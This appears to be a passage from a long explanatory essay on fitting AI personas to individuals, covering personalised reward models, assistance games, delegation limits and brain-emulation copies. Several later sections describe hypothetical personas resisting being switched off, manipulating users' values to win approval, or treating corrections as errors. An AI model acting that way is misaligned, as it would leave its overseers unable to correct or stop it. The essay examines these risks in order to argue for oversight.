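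A better test of values would ask about choices in which two things the person cares about conflict, preferably with something real at stake, and then ask follow-up questions that change the circumstances. It would score the persona on how well it predicts the ways she differs from similar people. It would also compare the persona's predictions with those of someone who knows her well, which the questionnaire studies don't do. The test would have to last longer than one question, because a persona can drift from the person it imitates over a long conversation. Predictions of what medical treatment someone would want need this kind of evidence most, since a mistake can't always be undone.

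Ruth's children can't run such a test, but they could run a small one. They could remove everything about her second attempt to sell from the archive, describe the circumstances to the persona, and ask what she would do. If it predicted that she would put the house up for sale and then withdraw it, that would count in its favour. They should also describe the same circumstances to a model with no information about Ruth, because if it gave the same answer, the persona's correct prediction would be only weak evidence that it resembles her.

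## How can a model be fitted to someone who is alive to correct it?

Ruth's children can test her persona only against what she left behind, but a living person can also say what their persona got wrong. Suppose Ruth's daughter, Anna, uses a persona of herself to answer the builders, insurer and buyer who write to her about the flooded house. She can reject its drafts, answer its questions and switch it off.

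### Why ordinary training averages people together

Developers usually fit language models to human preferences with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. A separate *reward model* learns to give higher scores to the replies that raters pick, and the developer then trains the language model to write replies that score highly. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula:

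P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two replies. This is the noisy-choice rule from inverse reinforcement learning, with two options and β set to 1.

The formula allows for careless raters but assumes that they all have the same tastes. Suppose that half of them like short replies and half like long ones:

| Reply | True score, first half | True score, second half | Score in one shared model |
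|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Long | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The first half pick the short reply over the medium one 73% of the time, and the second half 5% of the time. In the pooled data, the medium reply wins 61% of its comparisons with the short one and, by symmetry, with the long one. The language model therefore learns to write medium replies, although neither half likes them best.

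A medium reply is a tolerable compromise, but some averages are useless. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) simulated raters who wanted a robot to go to different places in a maze. A robot trained on their pooled preferences went to a place none of them wanted. When one group of raters was larger, the shared model reflected only that group's preferences.

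### A reward model for one person

Poddar and colleagues' alternative, variational preference learning, makes the score depend on the person as well as the reply. Anna first compares several pairs of replies. A neural network called an encoder turns her choices into *z*, a list of numbers that summarises her tastes, and estimates how uncertain that summary is. The reward model then calculates r(reply, z), so the same reply can score well for Anna and badly for her brother. Both networks learn from many people's comparisons, and training favours summaries that help predict each person's preferences.

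In one test, the method predicted 75% of simulated users' choices, against 50% for a shared model. But there were only two kinds of user, one who preferred helpful replies and one who preferred honest ones, and the researchers had removed the pairs of replies on which both kinds agreed. With four kinds of user, the method predicted 61% of choices and the shared model 53%. Assigning Anna to one of four groups is also much easier than learning how she differs from the rest of her group.

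More recent methods describe people in finer detail. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, calculate a person's reward as a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = Σₖ wₖφₖ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt and y the reply. Everyone shares the base functions φₖ, and only the weights wₖ are Anna's own. During training, the system adjusts the weights to fit a few of one user's comparisons, tests them on that user's other comparisons, and then changes the starting weights so that it can fit the next user better. It counts users more heavily if their tastes are hard to learn, because a good average score could otherwise hide poor results for unusual people.

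Anna won't want to make hundreds of comparisons, so *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses replies that nobody has rated. The system has to score these replies one at a time, but comparisons fix only the gap between two replies to the same prompt. A model might give 101 and 100 to two replies about the roof, and 1 and 0 to two replies about the insurance. It ranks both pairs correctly, yet the insurance reply Anna liked scores far below the roof reply she rejected. *PerSPL* pushes the average of each pair towards zero, which would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5. The system can then label the single replies it is confident Anna would like or dislike, and train on those labels. The labels are still guesses based on Anna's few comparisons, so they can't reveal a taste that those comparisons didn't cover.

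Xu and colleagues compared several methods on "unseen" users, who were absent from the main training but supplied some comparisons afterwards. The table shows the percentage of these users' further choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Method | PersonalLLM (simulated users) | HelpSteer2 (simulated users) | Reddit summaries (real users) | Chatbot Arena (real users) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
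| Ready-made impersonal model | 82.4 | 67.4 | 64.6 | 76.9 |
| One model trained on pooled comparisons | 89.0 | 63.2 | 64.3 | 78.1 |
| Cai and colleagues | 92.0 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 77.2 |
| Xu and colleagues | 95.5 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 81.0 |

For real people, the best personalised method beat the better impersonal one by about three points on chatbot replies and five to six on summaries. Cai and colleagues' method did slightly worse than the pooled model on chatbot replies. Variational preference learning scored only 57% on the Reddit summaries, but it ran on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, so this isn't a fair test of the method. As with digital twins, most of the accuracy comes from knowing what people in general prefer.

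*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found a similar limit. The best model it tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every domain, though Google has since released newer models. Larger models weren't reliably better. *P-GenRM* (2026) tries to help new users by grouping existing users' preferences into prototypes and borrowing from them. This should work well for Anna only if she resembles one of the prototypes.

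These reward models mostly learn which replies a person likes to receive, which is the information needed to fit an assistant. Anna would instead have to say which reply she would send to fit a persona, and she might have to say which result she wants, however the reply is worded, to fit a delegate.

### Choosing what to ask

A system can learn more from each answer by choosing its questions carefully. Poddar and colleagues' system picks the comparisons that it expects to tell it most about z. The expected information from an answer y is:

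I(z; y) = H(y) − E[H(y | z)]

H(y) measures how unpredictable the answer is now, and E[H(y | z)] measures how unpredictable it would be, on average, if the system knew the person's tastes. Suppose Anna is equally likely to want mainly a fast sale or mainly a high price. If she would accept a certain offer 90% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, asking about that offer yields 0.53 bits of information. With 60% and 50%, it would yield less than 0.01 bits. In Poddar and colleagues' simulated tasks, choosing questions this way achieved the same performance with half as many questions.

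Comparing options can't bring up a consideration that none of them contains. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) therefore has the language model ask open questions and follow up on the answers, partly because people lack perfect insight into what they want. The model might have asked Ruth whether "never sell" still held if repairs would use up the family's savings. The two readings of her words predict different answers, so asking this would have been far more useful than asking again how much she loved the house.

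However, how much a question is expected to reveal depends on which possibilities the system includes. If it includes only speed and price as things Anna might care about, its questions may never reveal that she wants the buyer to be a family. An open question such as "What would make you turn down a good offer?" is a safer start, though its expected information is harder to calculate.

### Treating a correction as evidence

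In an *assistance game*, the system is uncertain about the person's goal from the start and keeps learning while it acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalised the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot receive the same payoff:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot has only a probability for each possible θ. The robot's reward depends on what the human actually wants, not on the robot's estimate, so the robot has a reason to find out when its estimate is wrong.

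For example, Anna's persona might start with an 80% probability that she is happy for it to promise dates to builders. Suppose that she would delete a promised date 10% of the time if she were happy with such promises and 70% of the time if she weren't. When she deletes one, the probability that she is happy with them becomes:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 36%

One deletion is enough to stop the persona from promising dates without asking first. The deletion would give no reason to change to a persona that treated "arrange the repairs quickly" as its complete goal.

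If Anna reads the draft and leaves the date in, the probability rises to 92%. If she reads only half of her drafts, it should rise to about 85%, and if she reads none, it should stay at 80%. A persona that ignores how often she reads her drafts will gradually become more confident as she pays less attention.

The persona's uncertainty about Anna's goal also protects her only while it lasts. Once the persona is almost certain, it will treat her corrections as mistakes. It will do the same if its list of possible goals omits the real one. The game also assumes that Anna knows what she wants, but people often don't until they have to choose.

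*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that planning in such games is still too slow in general for a system to do while helping someone. The paper finds exact solutions for problems in which a single step can resolve the uncertainty about the person's goal, as one well-chosen question sometimes could. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated interactions and gives fast algorithms that approach 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward from the best joint strategy in hindsight. It also proves that no fast algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

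Approximate methods can now handle many more possible goals. Earlier experiments typically involved around ten, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) trained an assistant for a Minecraft-like building game with about 10^400. But a house made of blocks has a definite plan, and it is much less clear how anyone would list the possible values of a woman deciding what to do with her mother's home.

### Reviewing one's own profile

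A system could also show Anna what it has inferred about her and ask whether it is right. Yun and colleagues tested how people respond to this. Their 20 participants chatted with "Day", a Claude Sonnet 4 chatbot that behaved like a curious friend. Its instructions didn't mention values. Participants also completed a 57-question survey that scores 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for nature. In later interviews, they examined a map of the topics they had discussed and rated answers written by four personas without knowing how each was made. They also compared a chart of their survey results with one the model had inferred from the chats.

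The personas answered questions about wealth, community and topics that the participants had chosen themselves. On a scale from 0% for "not like me at all" to 100% for "very much like me", the average ratings were:

| Basis of the persona | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The person's chats | 77% |
| Their survey scores | 73% |
| Random values | 51% |
| Values opposite to theirs | 35% |

People could therefore tell a persona based on their own chats from its opposite without being told which was which. But the persona with random values scored 51%, partly because its answers were pleasant and general. One participant gave top marks to both his own persona and its opposite on the same question because he agreed with part of each answer.

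Participants accepted inferences that drew on specific things they had said and got the strength of a view right. One was impressed that the model had inferred his moderate concern for national stability from his reading, his strategy games and his plans for law school. They rejected inferences from trivial details. One man had rated wealth as important, but the model inferred that he didn't care about it, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. A woman had said she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the model inferred that she cared greatly about public shame, which she denied.

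When the model filled in the survey for each person, 30% of its answers matched theirs exactly and 64% came within one point on the six-point scale. Random guesses would come within one point about 44% of the time if people's answers were evenly spread. Fifteen participants said the chart from their own survey represented them better than the model's chart, and five chose the model's.

### Right or merely persuasive?

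Some of those who sided with the model had good reasons. One woman realised from its explanations that she had misread survey questions about leadership. Another participant's case is more worrying. He had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because he had never brought it up. After reading the explanation, he said the model was right and he just didn't think about it. The explanation equated silence with indifference, but it was fluent enough to make him doubt his own answer.

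A person's agreement with an inference is good evidence only if they would have objected to a mistake. Suppose an inference about Anna has a 50% chance of being true, and she agrees with 80% of true inferences. If smooth explanations also lead her to agree with 60% of false ones, her agreement raises the probability only to 57%.

A study could measure this by including false inferences, explained just as fluently. The blind ratings did something similar with the opposite persona, and people mostly rejected it. But the participants who changed their minds about their survey answers had read only explanations of the model's real inferences. Yun and colleagues therefore say they measured perceived rather than actual alignment. Their participants were also young, averaging 23, and came from the researchers' own networks.

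A persona's developer could get better evidence by asking for Anna's view before showing her the model's, or by recording a prediction about what she will do next month and hiding it from her until the month is over. The hidden prediction is the stronger test because it can't influence what she does. Yun and colleagues suggest adding "friction" to explanations, such as reasons against an inference, a statement of uncertainty, and links to the messages it was based on.

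These measures matter more if the system has something to gain, as in the "weaponized empathy" that Yun and colleagues warn about. They argue that people have some ability to detect bad motives in one another but not in text on a screen. Even a participant who could read the model's reasoning couldn't tell whether it served a hidden purpose. Yun and colleagues recommend keeping support separate from suggestions, so a persona that comforts Anna about her mother's house shouldn't recommend an estate agent in the same message.

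### Letting the persona act

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether a model could represent a participant in a group decision, meaning that the decision would be worth about the same to that participant if the model took their place. They used 1,662 online discussions in which members of small groups in Britain criticised a draft consensus statement. Models fine-tuned on some participants' critiques then wrote critiques on behalf of others, whose own critiques they had never seen. When these replaced the real critiques, the final statements were worth about as much to the participants, while critiques from models without the fine-tuning led to worse statements.

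That is encouraging, but another model estimated the statements' value, and nobody asked the participants. A second model, which compared the final statements, rated all the substitutes about equally when only one person's critique was replaced. Jarrett and colleagues think this is probably because the mediating system disregards unusual critiques. One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people away. The smaller fine-tuned model's critique only agreed with the draft, while the larger model's critique repeated his warning. If the mediating system ignored the warning, the final statement might be much the same with either substitute, though the participant would probably still mind the omission. Jarrett and colleagues intended these models for simulations and warned against using them in place of people who are accountable for a decision.

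If Anna did use a delegate, she would have to decide what it may do. She could let it arrange visits, spend up to £200 on urgent repairs and answer factual questions from the insurer, but not accept an offer or discuss her mother. These limits shouldn't depend on how accurately the persona predicts her choices, because even a close friend who knows exactly what she would pay for a new boiler may have no authority to buy one.

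Within those limits, the persona also needs a rule for when to ask. If p is the probability that it has chosen the action she wants, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of interrupting her, it should ask when:

(1 − p)L > c

Suppose an interruption costs Anna the equivalent of £3. If the persona is 95% sure that she is free on Tuesday and a wasted visit would cost £40, the expected loss is £2. That is less than the cost of interrupting her, so the persona should confirm the appointment without asking. If it is 99% sure that she would accept an offer for the house, but a mistake would cost £20,000, the expected loss is £200 and it should ask. This rule depends on the persona's probabilities being accurate, and current personas are worst at predicting what sets one person apart from others. It therefore makes sense to ask more often when a situation is new, when an action is hard to undo,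 or when the persona is relying mainly on what most people would want.

Anna must also be able to withdraw the persona's authority at any time. Cutting off its access to her email prevents new messages, but the builder may still be relying on something it promised yesterday. She would need a record of its commitments and a way to tell people that it no longer speaks for her. Yun and colleagues want the inferences to be "visible, bounded, and revocable". This is a separate requirement, because a company could end the persona's authority to act and still keep its profile of her.

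Anna should be able to switch the persona off regardless of its estimate of what she wants. If it were 99% confident that she valued its help, it might conclude that she had switched it off by mistake. The persona can weigh an ordinary correction as evidence, but it should stop as soon as she tells it to. It can learn from the order later if she turns it back on.

### When learning changes the person

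Critics may object that a system can't learn someone's values without affecting those values. Several participants in Yun and colleagues' study revised their views of themselves after reading the model's explanations, and one decided to stop opening his sentences with filler words after seeing a persona do it. The usual assistance game assumes that θ is fixed. If a system can influence θ and is trained to maximise Anna's later approval, it can succeed by making her want things that are easy to provide, as well as by giving her what she already wants.

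One reply is that friends and teachers change people too, and nobody thinks they should have no influence. This is fair when the influence is open and Anna can argue back. It is less convincing when the system gains from the change, as it would if its training rewarded it for every draft she accepted without edits.

A more practical response is to measure the drift. Each month, Anna could write some replies without seeing the persona's drafts and compare them with replies she wrote before she began using it. If her own replies had moved towards the persona's old mistakes, that would suggest it was shaping her. The comparison couldn't show whether a change was for the worse, because her views on the house might also have developed for reasons of her own. Tying the persona permanently to the old replies would create the opposite problem. Yun and colleagues warn that a profile made during a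 stressful period can turn a passing state into a lasting description, and Anna is fitting her persona in the months after her mother's death.

### When one person's values harm others

Another objection is that a system fitted perfectly to one person will also serve that person's worst aims. Suppose Anna wants to sell the house without telling the buyer about the flood. The payoff in a two-player assistance game includes the buyer's interests only as far as Anna cares about them.

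One response is to count everyone's interests. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) study a robot that serves several people and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs. This gives people a reason to exaggerate. If selling the house is worth 4 to Anna and keeping it is worth 5 to her brother, the robot should keep it, but Anna can reverse the decision by claiming that selling is worth 6. The paper examines whether people mislead less when they have to show their preferences through choices that require them to give something up. Even if that works, the robot would be an arbitrator for the family rather than Anna's delegate, and her brother would want a delegate of his own.

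A better comparison is a solicitor who takes the seller's side but won't lie to the buyer for her. The same limit on the persona protects people who never agreed to Anna's goals, so it doesn't need to come from her values. It should also cover people who appear in her messages. Yun and colleagues point out that a system that learns about someone from her conversations also builds profiles of her relatives and flatmates without their consent.

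The persona should tell Anna that it won't hide the flood, so that she can argue or deal with the buyer herself. It should also record the refusal as its own limit, not as her preference. Otherwise its profile of her would show that she chose to be honest with the buyer, and the persona might later use that choice to predict what she wants.

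## Would a perfect copy be aligned with its original?

Good questions and regular corrections can bring a persona closer to the person it imitates. Philosophers and AI researchers imagine a perfect copy as an *emulation* or *upload*, a copy of a person's mind running on a computer. Someone might make one by scanning a brain in enough detail to reproduce its workings, though nobody can yet do this with a human brain. An emulation would begin with everything the original person knows and values, so if it could still fail to serve her, accurate imitation alone can't make a persona aligned.

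If a company had scanned Ruth's brain without harming her while she was still living in the house, the copy would wake up remembering decades there. She would have all of Ruth's values, including one that both women would express as "I want to keep my home". But each would want the house for herself, so copying Ruth's values successfully would make the two women rivals.

A value like this is *indexical*, meaning it refers to whoever holds it. The term comes from the study of words such as "I", "here" and "now", because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when.

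### What the word "I" adds

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), the philosopher John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart only when he came to believe "I am making a mess".

Replacing "I" with a name makes the explanation incomplete. "John Perry is making a mess" explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". Replacing "now" with a clock time causes the same problem. In another of Perry's examples, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting and knows that it starts at noon, but he sits in his office until he believes that it starts now.

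Perry concluded that philosophers must distinguish what someone believes from the state of mind they are in when they believe it. Another shopper who thought "I am making a mess" would have been in the same state as Perry, but his belief would have been about himself, and false. The same distinction seems to apply to wishes. A brain scan copies the state, so Ruth and her copy have the same wish in one sense, but different events would fulfil each one's wish.

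In *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, Lewis (1979) argues that the object of a belief or desire is a property that the person ascribes to herself. Philosophers usually take the object to be a proposition, which Lewis understands as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Turner (2009), in *Fitting Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, describes how Lewis's theory applies to desire, hope and fear as well as belief. A woman who wants the village library to stay open wants to live in a world where it stays open, and either everyone in a world has that property or nobody does. If she wants to keep her home, she wants to be someone who keeps her home, a property she can have while another woman in the same world lacks it.

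Lewis imagines two gods who know every true proposition about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is. Similarly, Ruth and her copy could agree about every fact, including whose name is on the deeds, and still want different outcomes. More information wouldn't settle their dispute, because neither is mistaken.

Some values containing "my" don't put the two women in conflict. Both want "my grandchildren" to be safe, and they mean the same children. They would disagree only about which of them should take the children to the beach.

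Some philosophers doubt that words like "I" reveal a special kind of attitude, but Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintained that there are, in the sense he originally meant. The two women's quarrel over the house doesn't depend on who is right, because on either view their wishes can't both come true.

### Dividing ten units

How badly a copy would serve its original depends on how much each cares about the other. Suppose that one of them has to divide 10 units of something useful, such as money. Both have the same values, so whoever divides the units chooses the split that maximises:

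ln(own share) + a × ln(other's share)

The logarithm means that each extra unit matters less than the one before. The number a is the weight that she gives to her other self. If she keeps x, the other gets 10 − x, and at the best split a small transfer in either direction gains her nothing:

1/x = a/(10 − x)

She therefore keeps 10/(1 + a) and gives away 10a/(1 + a). With a = 0.5, Ruth keeps 6.7 units and gives her copy 3.3. If the copy divides the units instead, it keeps 6.7 and Ruth gets 3.3, even though the copy is psychologically identical to her and follows the same rule.

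The last column of the table gives the smallest number of units Ruth could divide herself and be as satisfied, by her own formula, as when the copy divides ten.

| Weight on the other self (a) | Ruth's share if she divides | Ruth's share if the copy divides | Units Ruth could divide herself and be as satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
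| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

When a = 1, each woman cares as much about the other as about herself, so both want an even split and the conflict disappears. When a is above 1, they disagree again because each wants the other to have more. With a = 2, the copy would give Ruth 6.7 units, but Ruth would want the copy to have that amount. So a woman who puts others first doesn't get a perfectly aligned agent by copying herself.

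The conflict also shrinks if Ruth mostly values impersonal things. Suppose she also cares about the library, which adds 8.5 × ln(library's share) to the formula. With a = 0.5, each woman would give the library 8.5 units, keep 1 for herself and give the other 0.5. They would disagree only about which of them gets the extra half unit.

Ruth might have chosen differently before the scan. If she had expected an equal chance of waking up as either woman, the best plan by her own formula would have been an even split for any positive value of a. She could have promised to divide things equally, and the copy would remember making the promise. But the copy now knows which woman she is, and if a is 0.5, breaking the promise would gain her 1.7 units. Whether the copy kept it would depend on how much Ruth cared about keeping promises.

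### Four claims about uploads

Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, is more hopeful about copies. In an online essay, *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), he proposes that emulation may be essentially the only way for a more intelligent agent to be almost perfectly aligned with a less intelligent one. His main example is a copy of himself, made by scanning his brain and run at high speed. He thinks the copy would still want to protect his family and friends, help save the world and learn the answer to a famous open problem in mathematics. He expects the copy would feel sentimental about him, and he would want it to succeed.

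Wyeth divides the position into four claims:

| Claim | Content | Wyeth's view of it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak upload sufficiency | A typical emulation cares at least a little about its original | Confident |
| Strong upload sufficiency | Near-perfect alignment is possible, even with the emulation acting solely for the original | Roughly true of some people but not all |
| Weak upload necessity | In practice, it is very hard to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person unless it is built around an emulation of her | Knows of no other convincing plan |
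| Strong upload necessity | A perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation | Reasonably plausible, perhaps for nearly everyone |

In the sharing example, weak sufficiency requires only that a be greater than zero, which is easy to believe of most people. But with a = 0.1, Ruth would get less than a tenth of the total. She could still end up better off if the copy were far more productive than she was. If it turned the 10 units into 1,000 and gave her the same fraction, she would get 91, ten times what she would have kept by dividing the original 10 herself. She would also depend on a copy that valued her a tenth as much as it valued itself.

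Strong sufficiency requires much more, and Wyeth's evidence for it is weak because it is mostly one person's prediction of how he would behave in a situation nobody has faced. Wyeth also allows for exceptions. A copy might try to take over its original's life if the original forced it to work constantly without reward, and torture could turn almost any copy against its original.

### Moving the centre

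Wyeth recognises that the argument depends on how indexical a person's values are. He expects most people to have some indexical values, because a mind too small to represent the whole world has to reason about its own errors and its place in the world, and its values probably build on that reasoning. For example, he wants to solve mathematical problems for the next ten thousand years, and it wouldn't be enough for somebody else to solve them.

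For the copy's work to satisfy that wish, Wyeth would have to count the copy as himself. He calls this "re-centering" his values on the emulation, and accepts that it can fail when values are highly indexical. It may be easier for someone who agrees with Parfit's argument in *Reasons and Persons* that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person. She could give her copy a weight close to 1. Ruth might not be persuaded. If she lived in a care home while her copy enjoyed the house, it would be little comfort to hear that she was enjoying it too.

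Under strong sufficiency in its fullest form, the copy instead acts to satisfy the desires the original had before the scan, and those desires are still about the original. Ruth could prepare for this by resolving that whichever woman wakes up as the copy will put the other first. Both women could endorse this resolution without contradiction because it assigns the duty to a role. In the sharing example with a = 0.5, the copy would then give Ruth 6.7 units and keep 3.3, which is the split Ruth would have chosen.

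The copy's reasons for honouring the resolution would have to outweigh her reasons for wanting the house. Wyeth thinks some people's copies would be sentimental enough about their originals to serve them in nearly all circumstances. Someone would have to alter the values of other people's copies after the scan, and those copies would then no longer be exact.

### Does serving someone require a copy of her?

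If the two necessity claims are true, no persona much short of an emulation could be fully aligned with its original. Wyeth argues that a person's values may be about as complex as her mind, so working out exactly what she values would require running that mind. A system that learned Ruth's goals through an assistance game would need an ever more detailed model of her. It could ignore some things, such as how she bends her wrist when flossing, but Wyeth suspects that a successful system would end up containing a full emulation.

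One reader objected that any powerful program pursuing its own goals would also build an accurate model of the people it deals with. Wyeth replied that having such a model is different from making it central to the program's decisions. The distinction is sound, since a fraudster can have an accurate model of his victim.

In the same discussion, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about decision theory and AI, argued that strong necessity depends on a disputed view in metaethics, the study of what moral and evaluative claims are about. People's values begin as a jumble of emotions, drives and conflicting intuitions. If there are facts about the right way to turn that jumble into definite preferences, an AI could use them without emulating anyone. Otherwise, the only way to settle what a person wants may be for her, or an emulation of her, to think it over and decide. Dai added that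 if the facts exist, an emulation might do worse than another kind of AI, because it might be unable or disinclined to discover them.

Wyeth answered that he thinks the second view is basically right, but that his plan for avoiding extinction doesn't rely on it. He expects that emulations that could work out their values would do so, or would have time to build something that could. This may be an adequate defence of the plan, but strong necessity still depends on the disputed view. Even if Wyeth is right about that view, a persona with a narrow task needs far less than a complete account of someone's values. A good solicitor can handle the sale of Ruth's house without a copy of her mind, if the solicitor can ask her about the few things that matter to the sale.

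Dai also asked about two kinds of people unlike Wyeth. Some want power or knowledge for themselves and wouldn't be satisfied if a copy had it. Others would be content to let an AI that resembles no one run the world if the outcome were good for everybody. Wyeth's reply didn't address this, although his essay had conceded that an emulation would be good enough for only some people. The first kind would gain little from a copy, and the second wouldn't need one, since anything that pursued the same impersonal aims would serve them as well.

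### Copies that grow apart

Even a perfect copy would match its original only at first. Ruth would carry on living in the house while her copy ran on a computer, so each would have experiences the other lacked. Wyeth admits that without countermeasures, a copy made by a single scan would drift from its original. The copy would have to keep studying Ruth to know what she now wanted. He suspects that strong sufficiency would usually decay into weak sufficiency over time, or worse.

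The problem is more urgent if the copy runs faster than a brain. Suppose Ruth's copy runs 100 times as fast, begins with a = 0.5, and loses 5% of her concern for Ruth in each year she experiences. After twenty such years, or about ten weeks for Ruth, a would be 0.18, and Ruth's share of the ten units would have fallen from 3.3 to 1.5. The 5% rate is invented, and the copy might instead grow fonder of Ruth with distance, but Ruth would have little time to notice either change.

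A reader similarly objected that his own values had changed within ten years and that a faster copy would diverge sooner. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the ways their values change. The reader thought this was mostly a tautology, since people judge the change by their current values, and said he could imagine a version of himself hundreds of years from now that he would find horrifying. Wyeth answered that his own past self would endorse him, and that adults are much more stable than children.

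Whatever is true of people in general, the reader has the stronger point when a copy is supposed to serve its original. If the copy has come to care less about the house, her own approval of that change can't show that she still serves Ruth. Ruth's approval would be better evidence, but Ruth may have changed too, in a different direction.

Another reader suggested that an AI could keep updating its model of the living person, which would help it follow her current wishes. Wyeth agreed that something like this might become necessary but thought it technically harder than imitation. A copy that regularly replaced its own wishes with Ruth's latest ones would also stop living out Ruth's character independently and become more like an assistant.

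### People are not aligned with one another

*3. Uploading*, part of a series of forum posts on AI and ethics, argues that uploads aren't aligned with people, or with each other, because people aren't aligned with one another. Having human desires is different from wanting other people's desires satisfied. Even very good parents keep some desires of their own, whereas a fully aligned agent would have no self-interested desires and would value its own survival only as a means of helping. Such an agent would be better than a saint by human standards, so copying a human could not produce it.

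*3. Uploading* concludes that uploads with superhuman abilities would be dangerous, since they could run faster than people, duplicate themselves and improve their own minds. It calls aligned AI the only solution to the problem of uploads, reversing some writers' proposal that uploading is the solution to AI alignment. Under its proposal for political rights, one person who becomes several copies would still have only one vote and one set of rights, so there would again need to be rules for dividing these between the original and the copies.

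How people treat strangers is an imperfect guide to how a copy would treat its original. Ruth and a stranger differ in their memories, families and convictions, as well as in whose comfort they prefer. Ruth and her copy would at first differ only in whose comfort they prefer, but that is enough for a quarrel about the house. Wyeth's weak sufficiency is compatible with most of *3. Uploading*, since people can care a little about someone and still treat her badly when doing so benefits them. The two positions differ mainly on how many people's copies would be loyal to their originals and how much power it would be safe to give those copies.

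They also disagree about people with dangerous values. One of Wyeth's readers had met a chief executive who was charming but seemed to place no moral value on others, and argued that an AI perfectly aligned with such a man would threaten humanity. Wyeth thought this risk was much smaller than the present risk from unaligned AI. He proposed emulating a fairly large number of people so that the decent ones could band together and enforce norms, as people do now. *3. Uploading* expects the fastest self-improver to dominate everyone else before that could work. In either case, the executive's copy might not be loyal to him, since it would share his apparent disregard for other people.

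### Where a persona has to stop imitating

To serve Ruth, a persona can't always do what Ruth would do in its place. It has to work out whom each of her wishes is about and apply the wish to that person. Railton's ideal adviser made a similar adjustment by considering what he would want for his actual self, not for his idealized self. If Ruth would have kept 6.7 of the ten units and wanted her copy to have the rest, her persona should see that she gets 6.7. Giving her all ten would override her wishes too.

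This applies only to conflicts between Ruth and the persona. If Ruth would have put her own interests ahead of a buyer's when negotiating a price, her persona can also put Ruth's interests first, within the limits of honesty. It should bargain as hard as she would have, but the money should go to her.

A persona can't learn from records of Ruth's behaviour where to make the adjustment. Before anyone copied her, Ruth made all her own choices, so the goals "I keep the house" and "Ruth keeps the house" would have led her to the same ones. The two goals differ only once something other than Ruth makes choices in her name. A system trained on her past could learn either goal and pass every test based on that past. Its builders would have to specify the right goal, or test the system in situations where the persona and Ruth could each gain at the other's expense.

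Some indexical values concern who does something, and these can matter even when the original and the copy have nothing to divide between them. Suppose Anna wanted to write the speech for her mother's funeral herself. A perfect imitation of Anna, asked to do what Anna would do, would write the speech. Even if it wrote exactly what she would have written, it would have deprived her of writing it herself. A persona aligned with her would find the dates and old photographs and leave the writing to her.

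Some AI research already aims to learn a person's values rather than imitate her behaviour. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) outlines a hypothetical method called "Physicalist Superimitation" which, despite its name, is meant to learn a user's values and act on them. It would still have to treat the user's "I" as referring to the user rather than to the AI.

### Does a language model have anything to gain?

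Ruth's copy was a rival because she could live in the house, or at least want to. A present-day persona is a language model continuing a text, with no home, no old age to save for and no evident stake in the outcome. When Anna's persona writes "I can't afford that" to the builder, the builder takes "I" to mean Anna, just as "I" in a ghostwritten speech means the speaker. Any money saved stays in Anna's account. On this view, the sharing problem disappears because there is no second self to receive a share. A persona that restarts from the same prompt in each conversation also has less opportunity to drift than an emulation that lives for years.

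A persona that feels nothing can still act as though it had a stake. Suppose someone tells Anna's persona that Anna plans to switch it off. Anna would object strongly if anyone proposed to end her life, so a persona that faithfully continues her messages might object too. If it could also send email or spend money, its objection could have practical effects. *3. Uploading* explicitly includes copies of this kind, in the form of an ordinary language-model architecture trained on enough data about one person to reproduce her behaviour accurately. It predicts that such a copy would have human desires and would be upset if people treated it as a slave.

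Present personas are less faithful than that prediction assumes. One of Wyeth's readers described a project to approximate uploads by giving a language model a very large prompt about one person, and reported surprisingly good results. Wyeth warned that fine-tuning a large general-purpose model is unlikely to produce an emulation that behaves as the person would in new situations, and that prompting is even less likely to work. If he is right, a present persona might fail Anna by resembling her too little, long before it was accurate enough to become her rival. But even a poor copy could imitate self-preservation, which is among the most common human traits and appears throughout the text that language models learn from.

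Researchers also disagree about whether advanced imitators could be dangerous in themselves. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an AI trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each fails. Most selfish people don't endanger the species, so the paper's conclusion could be correct even if an imitator regularly put itself ahead of the person it imitated.

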